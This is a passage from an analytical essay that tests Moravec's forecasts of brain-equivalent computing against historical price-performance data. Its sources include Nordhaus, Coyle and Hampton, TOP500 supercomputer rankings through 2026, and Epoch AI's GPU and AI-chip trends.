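| 10^16 | Kurzweil in 2005 | 6.6 | 11.3 years | 16.6 years |
| 10^17 | top of Carlsmith's main range | 10.0 | 16.9 years | 24.9 years |
| 10^18 | Sandberg and Bostrom, single neurons | 13.3 | 22.6 years | 33.2 years |
| 10^22 | Sandberg and Bostrom, electrical detail | 26.6 | 45.2 years | 66.4 years |

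At the faster pace, the plausible delay for a machine that does the brain's work is at most about 17 years, and less than six using Carlsmith's central figure. The delay for simulating the brain's electrical activity is 45 years or more, and few people would trust the doubling time to stay steady for that long.

The choice of measure has a similarly large effect. Using the MIPS formula lowers the target by a factor of 3.3, adjusting $1,000 for inflation doubles the budget, and counting 16-bit instead of 64-bit operations gains a factor of four. Together these choices amount to a factor of about 27, or 4.7 doublings. At 1.7 years per doubling, someone who makes all three would date the arrival of Moravec's machine eight years earlier than someone who makes none of them, even if both accept his estimate of the brain.

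## Long price histories of computing

Moravec's forecast date depends more on the doubling time than on any of his other assumptions. Several people have since measured doubling times, some using his list of machines and others gathering their own. For electronic computers up to about 2004, they found roughly the same growth as he did. Improvement in ordinary processors, the chips that run a computer's general programs, then slowed, and these processors have fallen far behind his forecast.

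### Nordhaus's price index

In *The Progress of Computing*, the economist Nordhaus (2001) measured how much cheaper calculation had become since clerks did it with pencil and paper. He compared 107 devices and found that computing per dollar had grown by an average of 55% a year since 1940.

As a check on Moravec, this first version was weak. Much of the data came from *Mind Children*, as AI Impacts noted in *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), and for the earliest computers Nordhaus also used Moravec's formula for computing power:

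(6 + log₂ memory + word length) ÷ ((7 × addition time + multiplication time) / 8)

The first bracket estimates how many bits of information one operation produces. The rest is the average time an operation takes, assuming seven additions for every multiplication. The formula needs only a few facts about a machine, so it works for computers that nobody can test any more.

A year later, the revised study, *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus, 2002), reported that Moravec had documented little of his data and that some of it was inaccurate. Nordhaus therefore began checking all of it against original sources. The final version, *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007), covers 253 devices. It takes the speeds of machines built between 1945 and 1961 mainly from US Army manuals, and those of recent machines from test programs. By then the series was a real check on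 Moravec's figures, although Nordhaus and Moravec still used some of the same methods.

Nordhaus had to join several measures of speed, from addition times to modern test suites, and small errors at each join could have added up. To check for this, a colleague timed a 1.7 GHz Dell computer on 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions. The machine was 470 billion times as fast as a person working by hand according to Moravec's formula and 410 billion times as fast according to the joined index, a small difference for a series that spans a factor of trillions.

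The rates below are Nordhaus's logarithmic rates converted to ordinary yearly growth. He adjusted prices for inflation, which makes his growth rates somewhat higher than they would be on Moravec's curve.

| Period | Growth in computing per dollar, per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| before 1945 | 0.6% | more than a century |
| 1945–1955 | 57% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 53% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 44% | 1.9 years |
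| 1975–1985 | 24% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 110% | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 84% | 1.1 years |

Moravec's doubling times for the electronic era hold up well. He estimated that computing per dollar doubled every two years from 1940 to 1980, and Nordhaus estimated 1.9 years for 1945 to 1980. For the years after 1980, Nordhaus estimated 1.1 years, or about 13 months, which is between Moravec's figures of 18 months for the 1980s and 12 months for the late 1990s. The 12-month doubling, the least certain part of the curve, continued until about the mid-2000s and slowed only slightly.

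The early part of the curve is much less accurate. Moravec thought that mechanical and electromechanical calculators had raised the speed of calculation a thousandfold between 1900 and 1940. Nordhaus found that the best machines before the war were only 10 to 100 times as fast as hand calculation, and that a typical device of 1900 to 1939 cut the cost of calculation to about a fifth of the cost by hand. As late as 1946, a Japanese postal official with an abacus beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in Japan, averaging 75 seconds per set of additions to the operator's 120. Nordhaus considered the price and speed data reasonably reliable for only 12 of his 32 technologies from before 1940, but estimates for the early machines differ by at most a factor of three, which is too little to explain the gap between a fivefold gain and a thousandfold one.

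The measured doubling time also depends on the test program. Between 1992 and 2002, computing per dollar doubled every 13 months on Nordhaus's own measure but every 16 months on WorldBench, which times common office and home programs. Getting from the $1,000 computers of 1990 to the 1998 target takes 26.6 doublings, so a difference of three months per doubling adds up to more than six years.

### McCallum's processors and the trends fitted to them

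John McCallum's *CPU Price Performance 1944-2003* lists the price and speed of machines from the Harvard Mark I onward, with speed measured on a scale where Digital's VAX 11/780 counts as 1 MIPS. The list does not seem to draw directly on Moravec, but it is less independent of Nordhaus, who used it for recent machines. McCallum and Nordhaus also both relied on measurements that Kenneth Knight of the RAND Corporation had published in 1966.

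The list also shows how much a curve can depend on the choice of machines. The VAX cost $500,000 in 1979 and provided 0.002 MIPS per $1,000. The Altair 8800, a hobbyist kit released four years earlier, cost $395 and ran at an estimated 0.028 MIPS, or 0.07 MIPS per $1,000. By these figures, the Altair offered 35 times as much computing per dollar. Few VAX owners could have done their work on Altairs, however many they bought, but a curve through the cheapest machines would start about five doublings higher than one through machines like the VAX.

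Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, fitted trends to McCallum's data. According to AI Impacts, they found that MIPS per dollar rose tenfold every 5.6 years, give or take about 0.3 years. FLOP/s per dollar, measured by solving systems of equations, rose tenfold every 7.7 years, with a range of 6.5 to 9.2. Growth in MIPS per dollar slowed in the 1970s and 1980s, then sped up to a tenfold rise every 3.5 years, much the same pattern that Nordhaus found.

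In 2015 AI Impacts compared these results with two other series. One was an older collection, mostly from Moravec, that Luke Muehlhauser and Rieber had extended to 2014. The other was Wikipedia's list of the cheapest hardware that could deliver a billion FLOP/s. AI Impacts could not confirm the list's latest entry, which was more than ten times cheaper than anything its researchers could find. Two of the four series therefore draw on Moravec's data, and one of the others is doubtful. Even so, all four showed that computing per dollar had recently grown tenfold every 3.5 to 4 years.

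In 1990, $1,000 bought 1 MIPS of computing, which would have to increase tenfold eight times to reach the target Moravec set in 1998. The table shows when each trend would have reached that target if it had continued steadily from 1990.

| Trend | Years per tenfold rise | $1,000 buys the 1998 target |
|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, MIPS, latest years | 3.5 | 2018 |
| AI Impacts, 25 years to 2015 | 4 | 2022 |
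| Rieber and Muehlhauser, 1940–2014 | 5.2 | 2032 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, MIPS, whole period | 5.6 | 2035 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, FLOP/s, whole period | 7.7 | 2052 |

At the average growth rate since the 1940s, the $1,000 machine would have arrived after 2030. Moravec's date depended on the faster growth of recent years continuing for a good while. McCallum's list ends in 2003 and Nordhaus's in 2006, so neither could show whether it did.

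AI Impacts (2017) found a much slower pace, estimating that the cheapest computing was taking 10 to 16 years to improve tenfold. The researchers used two sets of data on graphics cards, which were by then the cheapest source of FLOPs. One set gave the manufacturers' peak speeds, and the other came from Passmark, a company that publishes test scores and prices. The Passmark data showed performance per dollar doubling every 3.7 years. To avoid errors and unusual bargains, the researchers tracked cards near the top of Passmark's value list but excluded the very best.

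This result deserves less weight than the long series. Grace (2017), who worked on it, described prices and speeds that contradicted one another everywhere. She explained that a trend spanning ten or fifteen orders of magnitude can still be visible when some points are wrong by a factor of a thousand, but much smaller errors can obscure changes over five years. The new prices also did not line up with the old trends, and many were far lower than those trends predicted. Grace thought the slowdown was probably real, but Epoch AI later measured much faster growth for graphics cards and AI chips. The stronger evidence of a slowdown comes from ordinary processors.

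### Why ordinary processors slowed

For decades, smaller transistors brought higher speed at no cost in power. The power that a transistor uses for switching depends on three things:

power = capacitance × voltage² × clock speed

If engineers halve all the dimensions of a transistor, its capacitance (the charge it has to move for each volt) halves. They can also halve the voltage and double the clock speed, which is the number of steps the chip can take each second. Power is proportional to capacitance, the square of the voltage, and clock speed, so each transistor uses ½ × ¼ × 2 = ¼ of the power. Four times as many transistors fit in the same area, so the chip uses no more power than before. This relationship is called Dennard scaling, after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard.

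Voltage reductions ended around 2004 because transistors had become so small that at lower voltages they leaked too much current when they were supposed to be off. With the voltage fixed, the same step gives ½ × 1 × 2 = 1, so each transistor uses as much power as before, and four times as many of them produce four times the heat in the same area. Manufacturers responded by holding the clock speed down. In Nordhaus's data, the typical computer went from 8 million clock cycles a second in the 1980s to 182 million in the 1990s and 1.8 billion in 2000 to 2006, but clock speeds then stalled.

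Transistors kept shrinking, and manufacturers used the extra ones to put several processors, or cores, on each chip. Eight cores can do eight separate jobs at once, but they do little to speed up a job in which each step depends on the one before.

The economists Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, measured what this did to prices. They continued Nordhaus's work with new data, matching the prices of processors to their scores on the SPEC tests, an industry standard based on real programs. Some of these tests time a single task, and others count how many tasks a chip completes in a given time. Their published rates are base-10 logarithms, so a figure printed as 1.4% means growth of about 3% a year. Converted to ordinary growth in computing per dollar, after inflation, the results are:

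| Period | Average of four tests | Many tasks at once | Single task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | 57% a year | 80% a year | 29% a year |
| 2005–2015 | 23% a year | 29% a year | 15% a year |
| 2015–2022 | 3% a year | 12% a year | 6% a year |

The last two columns are for programs that work with whole numbers. The average for the final period is so low partly because, on the test of single tasks with fractional numbers, a dollar bought 13% less computing each year. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI and other heavy users, and the chip shortages after 2020, may have kept prices up, although the slowdown began before the shortages.

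The figures for many tasks are probably the fairest to Moravec, because his target is a total number of instructions and the retina's million detections can run at the same time. On that measure, the doubling time was 14 months from 2000 to 2005, about what he had expected. It then lengthened to 2.8 years, and later to almost six.

These data are independent of Moravec's, but they differ from his because the SPEC scores come mostly from servers and the prices are for the processor alone. Nordhaus gives the example of a $218 Intel processor in a Dell computer that cost $809 in late 2005. The other parts tend to get cheaper more slowly than the processor, so computing per dollar spent on a whole computer has probably grown even less than the table suggests.

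In 1998 Moravec listed rising heat among the problems that worried engineers, and he expected the industry to solve them. He predicted that existing techniques would keep up their pace for another decade. This was a fair estimate, but nothing later restored that pace in ordinary processors.

### The forecast in MIPS

In 1998, Moravec forecast chips of more than 100,000 MIPS by about 2007 and home computers of 100 million MIPS before 2030. Both forecasts can be checked in MIPS, the unit he used.

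The chips were probably a few years late. Nordhaus rated the largest supercomputer of November 2006 at 133 × 10^15 times the speed of hand calculation, and 53,000 times the speed of the best personal computer on his list. On his scale, 1 MIPS is 150 million times the speed of hand calculation, which gives for the personal computer:

133 × 10^15 / 53,000 / (150 × 10^6) ≈ 17,000 MIPS

That is a sixth of what Moravec expected a single chip to do a year later. At the pace of 1995 to 2006, the remaining 2.6 doublings would have taken until about 2009. According to AI Impacts, Rieber and Muehlhauser's series rises from 0.2 MIPS per dollar in 2000 to about 630 in 2014. If growth was steady, $1,000 began to buy 100,000 MIPS around 2011. Both dates are estimates from trends, but they suggest that Moravec's forecast was two to four years early, a small error over ten years.

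Moravec's price curve was also not far off around 2015. Grace (2015) read about 2.3 million MIPS per $1,000 from his extended graph for that year. She converted this to $1 per billion FLOP/s and estimated the actual price at $3. Rieber and Muehlhauser's figure for 2014 comes to 630,000 MIPS per $1,000, between a quarter and a third of the graph's 2015 value.

The gap has since become much wider. There is no good measurement in MIPS for 2026, but Coyle and Hampton's growth rates allow an estimate, assuming the 2015 to 2022 rates have continued. One calculation starts from the 2014 figure, and another starts from Moravec's 1990 figure of 1 MIPS per $1,000 and uses Nordhaus's rates up to 2005.

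| Starting point | MIPS per $1,000 in 2026, many-task rates | MIPS per $1,000 in 2026, average rates |
|---|---|---|
| 630,000 MIPS in 2014 | 3 million | 1.1 million |
| 1 MIPS in 1990 | 0.8 million | 0.2 million |

The highest of these is only 3% of the 1998 target and 30% of the 1988 target. The growth rates are adjusted for inflation, so the $1,000 is in 2014 or 1990 dollars, and $1,000 today would buy less. At 12% growth a year, ordinary processors would need another 30 years to go from 3 million MIPS to 100 million. If home computers meet the forecast before 2030, it will be because of their graphics processors.

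### Whether growth is faster than exponential

Moravec thought that doubling times might go on shrinking, and Kurzweil later published a graph with the same upward bend. An essay on the discussion site LessWrong, *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), defends this reading against the doubling times of two to three years that other researchers had measured. The essay's author fitted a curve in which the logarithm of computing per dollar itself grows exponentially:

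log C = a + b × e^(ct)

Here C is computing per dollar, t is time, and a, b and c are constants. The doubling time on such a curve keeps shrinking, and in the author's fit it was down to 0.93 years in 2023. The author explains the slower measurements by supposing that every technology starts slowly, speeds up and levels off. A study of graphics processors alone would therefore show one technology levelling off but miss the jump to the next. On this view, computing could become about 1,000 times cheaper by 2030, compared with only 10 times cheaper under a steady exponential.

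The switch to graphics processors is good evidence for the jumps. The author's one new data point is AMD's RX 7600, a graphics card that cost $270 in 2023 and has a peak speed of 21.4 trillion FLOP/s. That is 7.9 × 10^13 FLOP/s per $1,000, far more than any ordinary processor offered. A forecaster who looked only at ordinary processors in 2015 would have missed this jump.

But the same card is evidence against a shrinking doubling time. Counting one FLOP as one instruction, it is 26 doublings above the $1,000 computer of 1990. Those doublings took 33 years, or 15 months each, while Moravec had already reported a doubling every 12 months in the late 1990s. The comparison also overstates the card's performance for its price, since it uses peak speed and leaves out the price of the rest of the computer.

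The forecast of a thousandfold gain by 2030 also does not follow from the curve. A doubling time of 0.93 years multiplies computing per dollar by about 180 in seven years. If the doubling time kept shrinking at the rate needed to fall from four years around 1920, Moravec's figure for the calculator era, to 0.93 years in 2023, the gain would be about 240-fold. One reader asked where the 1,000 came from and whether the curve, if fitted earlier, would have predicted the progress that followed. The author replied that it was an eyeballed fit to Kurzweil's graph and guessed that the gain would be at least a hundredfold.

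Nordhaus's data suggest that steady exponential forecasts for the decade ahead would sometimes have been too optimistic, whereas the author claims that over the past hundred years they would always have been too cautious. Growth rose sharply around 1945 and again around 1985. In between, growth in 1955 to 1965 was no faster than in the decade before, and it then fell for two decades. It has also slowed since the 1990s, so a forecaster in 1995 who extended the previous ten years would have been too optimistic. Much of the upward bend in the century-long curve comes from the slow years before 1945. A straight line with two changes of slope therefore describes the record up to 2006 about as well as an accelerating curve, and it does not imply further acceleration.

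The choice of machines can also exaggerate the bend. Moravec plotted 150 computers, good and bad, and the early ones scatter widely. Adding only the best buy of 2023 compares one of today's best machines with typical older ones. A list of only best buys shows no acceleration in recent decades. A former chip designer who commented on the essay used Wikipedia's list of cheap hardware, where a hundredfold improvement took six years from 1997, nine years from 2003 and eleven years from 2012. AI Impacts had found this list doubtful, so the exact intervals may be wrong, but the errors would have to be large to hide a shrinking doubling time.

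Other readers objected on physical grounds. Transistors cannot be smaller than atoms. Manufacturers can stack them in layers, but most of a stacked chip would have to stay switched off at any moment to limit its power use. A reliable circuit would probably also need more than a hundred times the minimum energy for erasing a bit. These limits rule out endless acceleration, but they do not show how soon it must end. The essay's author answered that the curve tracks price, which can fall through mass production and competition even if chips get no faster.

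Nvidia, the main seller of AI chips, reportedly kept 80% to 90% of the sale price of its H100 as profit over manufacturing cost, so competition could make such chips several times cheaper. The former chip designer pointed out that these margins leave out research and other costs. AMD, which made the card in the essay, earned only $0.4 billion in operating profit on sales of $23 billion in 2023, so it had little room to cut prices. A company can also give up a large margin only once, and an accelerating curve would need another gain of that size every few years.

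## Supercomputer rankings since 1997

Moravec expected the largest supercomputers to match the brain about two decades before home computers did. A small group of computer scientists has published the TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, every June and November since 1993. According to the speeds it lists, supercomputers passed his 1988 target in 2002 and his 1998 target in 2005, both earlier than he had forecast.

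### The Linpack test

A machine's place on the list depends on a single test, High Performance Linpack. The machine solves n equations with n unknowns, where every unknown appears in every equation, and it works with 64-bit numbers throughout. The solution takes about ⅔n³ FLOPs, and dividing this by the running time gives the machine's sustained speed. Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues (2026), who compile the list, record n = 37.6 million for LineShine, the Chinese machine that has led since June 2026:

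⅔ × (3.76 × 10^7)³ ≈ 3.6 × 10^22 FLOPs

LineShine ran at 2.198 × 10^18 FLOP/s, so the test took about four and a half hours. That speed is 80% of the machine's peak. Other machines fall further below their peak speeds. Aurora, an American supercomputer in fourth place, sustains only 51%, according to TOP500 (2026).

Linpack can overstate or understate a supercomputer's power relative to the brain. Its 64-bit precision is probably more than a brain-like program needs, and the same machines run much faster with shorter numbers. El Capitan, the American machine in second place, reaches 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP/s on Linpack and 16.7 × 10^18 on a version that uses shorter numbers for most of its calculations, according to Открытые системы's *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (2026).

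However, Linpack makes unusually light demands on memory. LineShine's run used about 25 million FLOPs for every number in the original equations, so the processors could do a great deal of arithmetic on each batch of data they fetched. A program that simulates signals between neurons would fetch the strength of one connection, use it once or twice and go on to the next. A second test, HPCG, is closer to that kind of work, because each of its equations involves only a few of the unknowns and the processors spend most of their time waiting for data. LineShine also leads the HPCG ranking, but at 2.2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, 1% of its Linpack speed.

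Moravec's own unit, instructions per second, gives a similar result. LineShine has 13.8 million cores, each running at 1.55 billion clock ticks a second. If every core completed just one instruction per tick, the machine would do 2.1 × 10^16 instructions per second. Its Linpack speed is a hundred times higher because each core can do up to 128 FLOPs per tick. LineShine's speed is therefore 22,000 times the 1998 target on Linpack, and a little more than 200 times the target on HPCG or by this cautious count of instructions.

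The list also omits machines whose owners did not run Linpack and submit the result, as The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025) points out. LineShine, for example, entered the list in first place. An unlisted machine may have reached any of the targets earlier, so the dates below are the latest possible dates when each Linpack speed was first reached.

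### When supercomputers passed the targets

The first row of the table shows the leader when Moravec submitted his 1998 paper, and the last row shows the leader today. Each machine in between was the first on the list to pass another power of ten.

| List | Machine | Linpack speed (FLOP/s) | Multiple of the 1998 target |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1997 | ASCI Red, US | 1.3 × 10^12 | 0.013 |
| June 2002 | Earth Simulator, Japan | 3.6 × 10^13 | 0.36 |
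| June 2005 | BlueGene/L, US | 1.4 × 10^14 | 1.4 |
| June 2008 | Roadrunner, US | 1.026 × 10^15 | 10 |
| November 2011 | K computer, Japan | 1.05 × 10^16 | 105 |
| June 2018 | Summit, US | 1.2 × 10^17 | 1,200 |
| June 2022 | Frontier, US | 1.1 × 10^18 | 11,000 |
| June and November 2026 | LineShine, China | 2.198 × 10^18 | 22,000 |

Moravec's starting estimate was right. He put the largest supercomputers of 1998 at a few million MIPS, and the formula that Sandberg and Bostrom fitted converts ASCI Red's speed to 3 million MIPS.

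The Earth Simulator, a Japanese climate-modeling computer, reached more than three times the 1988 target. BlueGene/L, an IBM machine at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, took first place in November 2004 at 7 × 10^13 FLOP/s. It passed the 1998 target seven months later, after IBM had enlarged it, and further expansion raised its speed to 4.8 × 10^14 (TOP500, 2008). Moravec had forecast more than 10^14 for about 2007, so he was two years too cautious. Ferguson (2008) counted seven machines above 10^14 FLOP/s on the November 2007 list and twelve on the next one.

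With the fitted formula, the targets fall to 4 × 10^12 and 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, and the dates become earlier, 2000 and 2002. The cautious count of instructions makes them later. Roadrunner had 122,400 cores, and the slower of its two processor types ran at 1.8 billion cycles per second. At one instruction per cycle, it executed at least 2.2 × 10^14 instructions per second in June 2008, within about a year of Moravec's date. The supercomputer forecast holds up reasonably well even by this unfavorable measure.

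Bostrom's forecasts from the same period were also right. The fastest computers reached his lower figure, 10^14, on Linpack in 2005 and his upper figure, 10^17, in 2018, both within the years he had forecast.

Higher estimates of the brain's computing power give later dates, but most of those dates have also passed. Roadrunner passed Carlsmith's central figure of 10^15 FLOP/s in 2008, and Summit passed 10^17, the top of his main range, in 2018. On HPCG, which may be a better guide to how a brain-like program would run, LineShine still exceeds 10^15 but reaches only about a fifth of 10^17. If simulating the brain's electrical activity takes 10^22 FLOP/s, it would require about 4,500 machines like LineShine, even at Linpack speed.

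From November 1997 to June 2008, the speed of the leading machine doubled every 13 months, close to the 12 months that Moravec had reported for ordinary computers. It then doubled every 17 months until Frontier, the first machine on the list to sustain 10^18 FLOP/s. The Next Platform reported that the list still had no such machine in November 2021, and Günsch's *445.000 im Durchschnitt* dates Frontier's first appearance to June 2022. In the four years since, the top speed has doubled only once.

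Supercomputers kept up this pace for years after ordinary processors had slowed, partly because their builders could connect more processors and pay for more electricity than a household could. Roadrunner drew 2.3 megawatts, and LineShine draws 42. Builders also turned early to chips designed to do many calculations at once. Roadrunner paired each core of its ordinary AMD processors with an improved version of the chip from Sony's PlayStation 3, a design that TOP500's *No. 1 system from June 2008 to June 2009* describes as unusual for its time. Most of the large machines that followed used GPUs in a similar way.

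LineShine has no GPUs and uses 45,360 general-purpose processors with 304 cores each. *TOP500 at ISC’26* (Cozma, 2026) gives each processor a peak speed of 6 × 10^13 FLOP/s at 64-bit precision, more than half the 1998 target. Ordinary processors have fallen far behind Moravec's curve, and this one appears close to the target mostly because its speed is measured in FLOP/s rather than MIPS. If each core executes one instruction per clock tick, the chip does about 470,000 MIPS, or half of one per cent of the target.

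### What the machines cost

Moravec forecast prices as well as speeds. In 1988 he expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach 10^13 operations per second before 2010. Virginia Tech reached that speed in 2003 with a cluster of 1,100 Apple Macintosh G5 desktop computers, each with two processors, which ranked third on the November 2003 list at 1.03 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Moravec put the cluster's cost at about $6 million and dated it to 2004, the year the university rebuilt it with a different model of Macintosh. He did not say what the $6 million covered, but even if the building, cooling and labour had added another $3 million, the university would still have spent less than $10 million, six years before his deadline.

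Roadrunner confirms the trend with far more specialised hardware than the desktop computers a university bought in bulk, possibly at an exceptionally low price. At Roadrunner's price, 10^13 FLOP/s cost about $1 million in 2008, a tenth of what Moravec had allowed.

Published costs for Roadrunner differ. Ferguson called it a $100 million machine, while *Roadrunner*, a fact sheet from its owner, Los Alamos National Laboratory, gives approximately $120 million for all phases of the project. The first phase was a separate cluster of ordinary processors, which ran at 7.1 × 10^13 FLOP/s and had been in use for almost a year when the full machine set its record. The higher figure therefore probably covers more than the computer on the list.

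For Frontier, the US Department of Energy announced a contract worth more than $600 million in 2019, which included money for developing the technology. Dividing each cost by the Linpack speed gives the price of one brain-equivalent on Moravec's 1998 estimate:

| Machine | Year | Reported cost | Cost per 10^14 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia Tech's cluster | 2003 | about $6 million | $58 million |
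| Roadrunner | 2008 | $100–120 million | $10–12 million |
| Frontier | 2022 | more than $600 million | about $54,000 |

Roadrunner cost more than the tens of millions of dollars in Moravec's 1998 forecast, but it was ten times as fast as the forecast required. A machine a tenth of its size would have cost about $10 million to $12 million, though the cost of designing it would not have fallen in proportion. The forecast price looks about right, and perhaps a little high.

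Between Roadrunner and Frontier, the price of 10^14 FLOP/s halved about every 22 months, slower than the 12 to 18 months Moravec had reported. Frontier's price of $54,000 would have to halve almost six more times to reach $1,000. At the same pace, that would happen around 2033, a few years after his forecast of "before 2030". However, the table's three purchases are too few to establish a trend, and supercomputer buyers also pay for 64-bit arithmetic and fast connections between thousands of processors, which a home computer doesn't need.

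None of these prices includes electricity. Roadrunner used about 230 kilowatts for each 10^14 FLOP/s, which would cost $200,000 a year at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. For the same speed, LineShine needs 1.9 kilowatts, or about $1,700 a year, and the brain uses 20 watts. LineShine's electricity alone would exceed Moravec's $1,000 within eight months, though a year of it would still cost far less than a year's wages, the comparison that mattered to him.

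### What people used them for

As Moravec had expected, the owners of the early machines used them mostly for physical simulation. Los Alamos used Roadrunner's first cluster for classified weapons work and planned to use the full machine for weapons science and other physical simulations, from the behaviour of molecules to the history of the universe. The tenth-fastest machine of June 2008 belonged to the exploration division of the oil company Total. Moravec wrote in 2004 that several supercomputers could already do more than 10 trillion operations a second but were "not available for robotics work". The brain simulations on IBM's Blue Gene machines were an exception, but the neuroscientists who ran them were trying to study nerve tissue, not to build a machine that could think.

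From about 2005, some supercomputers were powerful enough, by Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, to run humanlike programs. Hardly anyone tried to write such programs on them, so the absence of a thinking machine in 2008 is weak evidence against his estimate. That absence is consistent with his view that progress would wait until ordinary researchers could afford the hardware, and with his critics' view that the field lacked the right ideas. The rankings do not show which view is right.

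The division between scientific computing and AI has since weakened. Microsoft's Eagle, seventh on the current list, is a cloud machine that uses the same Nvidia H100 chips as many AI data centres. In *SC'26 recap*, an account of the conference where the organisers presented the latest list, Lockwood (2026) found that many scientific computing centres had begun serving AI models to their users sooner than expected, and that some users had started running AI agents on the machines before the centres were ready. LineShine, by contrast, seems to do largely traditional scientific computing. It runs 22 applications that use the whole machine, according to *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026). Research done with one of its programs was a finalist for the 2026 Gordon Bell Prize, an award for scientific supercomputing.

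The rankings have become a poorer guide to the largest computers. Only 27 of the 500 systems on the November 2026 list were new, the fewest ever "by a wide margin" (TOP500, 2026), and the top ten had not changed since June. The combined speed of all 500 rose by 4.4% in six months, to 1.96 × 10^19 FLOP/s. At that pace, it would double in about eight years. Even the slowest machine on the list runs at 2.9 × 10^15 FLOP/s, 29 times the 1998 target.

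The organisers explained that more and more new hardware is going into large AI clusters and that growth has moved to "AI factories", according to 翁, who cited the American trade publication Network World. Companies that own such clusters have little reason to interrupt their work for a Linpack run, and Stokel-Walker describes the test as a distraction for them in *The supercomputer race no longer means what it used to* (2026). Most of these private clusters are therefore missing from the list, so the organisers' explanation is plausible, but the list alone cannot confirm it.

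Stalled energy efficiency may also have contributed to the slowdown at the top of the rankings, alongside the diversion of hardware. Frontier delivers 55 billion FLOP/s per watt, El Capitan 61 billion and LineShine 52 billion, so the leading machines have hardly become more efficient at 64-bit arithmetic since 2022. Between Roadrunner and Frontier, efficiency had risen more than a hundredfold. At LineShine's efficiency, a machine with ten times its Linpack speed would draw more than 400 megawatts.

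## Prices of graphics processors and AI chips

64-bit arithmetic stopped getting faster largely because of chip makers' design choices. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 64-bit speed of Nvidia's best chips peaked with the H100 in 2022 and then fell. The B300 of 2025 has very few 64-bit units, which leaves more of the chip for arithmetic on the shorter numbers that AI developers use. Moravec's forecast of a $1,000 machine now depends on chips of this kind, because ordinary processors have reached only a few per cent of his 1998 target.

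### How a GPU does more arithmetic for the money

An ordinary processor core uses much of its circuitry to run one list of instructions quickly. It predicts which way the program will branch, finds later instructions it can run early, and keeps recently used data nearby. A GPU does much less of this. One control circuit sends the same instruction to a whole group of simple arithmetic units, and each unit applies it to a different number. Games need this kind of work because they colour millions of pixels by the same rule.

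In one tick of the clock, each unit can multiply two numbers and add the product to a third, which counts as two FLOPs. The peak speed follows from the number of units and the clock rate. AMD's Radeon HD 7790, a gaming card that went on sale for $149 in March 2013, has 896 units and a clock that ticks a billion times a second:

896 × 2 × 10^9 ≈ 1.8 × 10^12 FLOP/s

In 2017 Nvidia added units to its chips that multiply small matrices (tables of numbers). The first version could multiply two 4 × 4 matrices and add a third in one clock cycle, which takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions. Each number in the first two matrices is used in four multiplications, so the chip does more arithmetic for every number it fetches. The units also work with numbers stored in fewer bits. Halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed, because the circuits are smaller and there is less data to move.

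Moravec's forecasts in MIPS assumed general-purpose computers, but graphics processors and AI chips are more specialized. When units in a group need different branches of a program, the group has to run both branches in turn, with some of its units idle each time. Matrix units can only multiply and add matrices.

Moravec based his estimate on the retina, which applies the same few operations at a million places at once, and this kind of work suits a GPU. He also rated Deep Blue's speed at chess at 3,000 times its speed on other tasks. An AI chip is much less specialized than Deep Blue, because neural networks consist mostly of matrix multiplication and have proved useful for a great many tasks. A GPU's rating is a fair measure of the hardware needed to do the brain's work if the program is a neural network, but it is far too high if the program is a collection of modules that programmers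 design by hand, as Moravec expected in the 1990s.

### How fast price-performance has grown

In 2022 Epoch AI merged two collections of GPU data, removed duplicates and dropped GPUs from before 2006, when they were hardly usable for general computing. That left 470 models from AMD, Intel and Nvidia, released up to 2021. Their peak 32-bit speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95% interval of 2.24 to 2.72. For the 26 models that researchers had used to train notable AI systems, the doubling time was 2.07 years. The difference was not statistically significant, and Epoch AI suspected that it arose partly because AI laboratories moved to better GPUs as their budgets grew.

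Epoch AI also tracked the GPU with the most computing per dollar in each month. Computing per dollar for these GPUs doubled every 2.95 years, more slowly than for the typical card. This rate is more relevant to Moravec's forecast, because someone trying to get as much computing as possible for $1,000 would choose the GPU with the most computing per dollar.

Del Sozzo and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied only Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, covering 102 models from 2007 to 2025. For chips with matrix units, they used the speed of those units. Speed at 16 bits grew by 62% a year and release prices by 15%, so speed per dollar grew by 41%. For the fastest chip each year, speed grew by 69% a year and price by 23%. The study's price data are its weak part because Nvidia seldom publishes prices for these chips and large customers negotiate their own. The researchers therefore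 had to leave about a third of the models out of the per-dollar results.

Both studies count each model once, regardless of how many units were sold. For its 2023 to 2025 series, Epoch AI instead divided the combined performance of all the AI chips sold in each quarter by the total spent on them. The series covers 24 chip models and measures performance as operations multiplied by their bit length.

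| Hardware | Precision | Growth in speed per dollar | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 (Epoch AI) | 32 bits | 33% a year | 2.46 years |
| 26 GPUs used for machine learning (Epoch AI) | 32 bits | 40% a year | 2.07 years |
| Best buy of each month (Epoch AI) | 32 bits | 26% a year | 2.95 years |
| Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 (Del Sozzo and colleagues) | 32 bits | 31% a year | 2.5 years |
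| The same GPUs | 16 bits (32 before 2016) | 41% a year | 2.0 years |
| AI chips by sales, 2023–2025 (Epoch AI) | operations × bits | 49% a year | 1.7 years |

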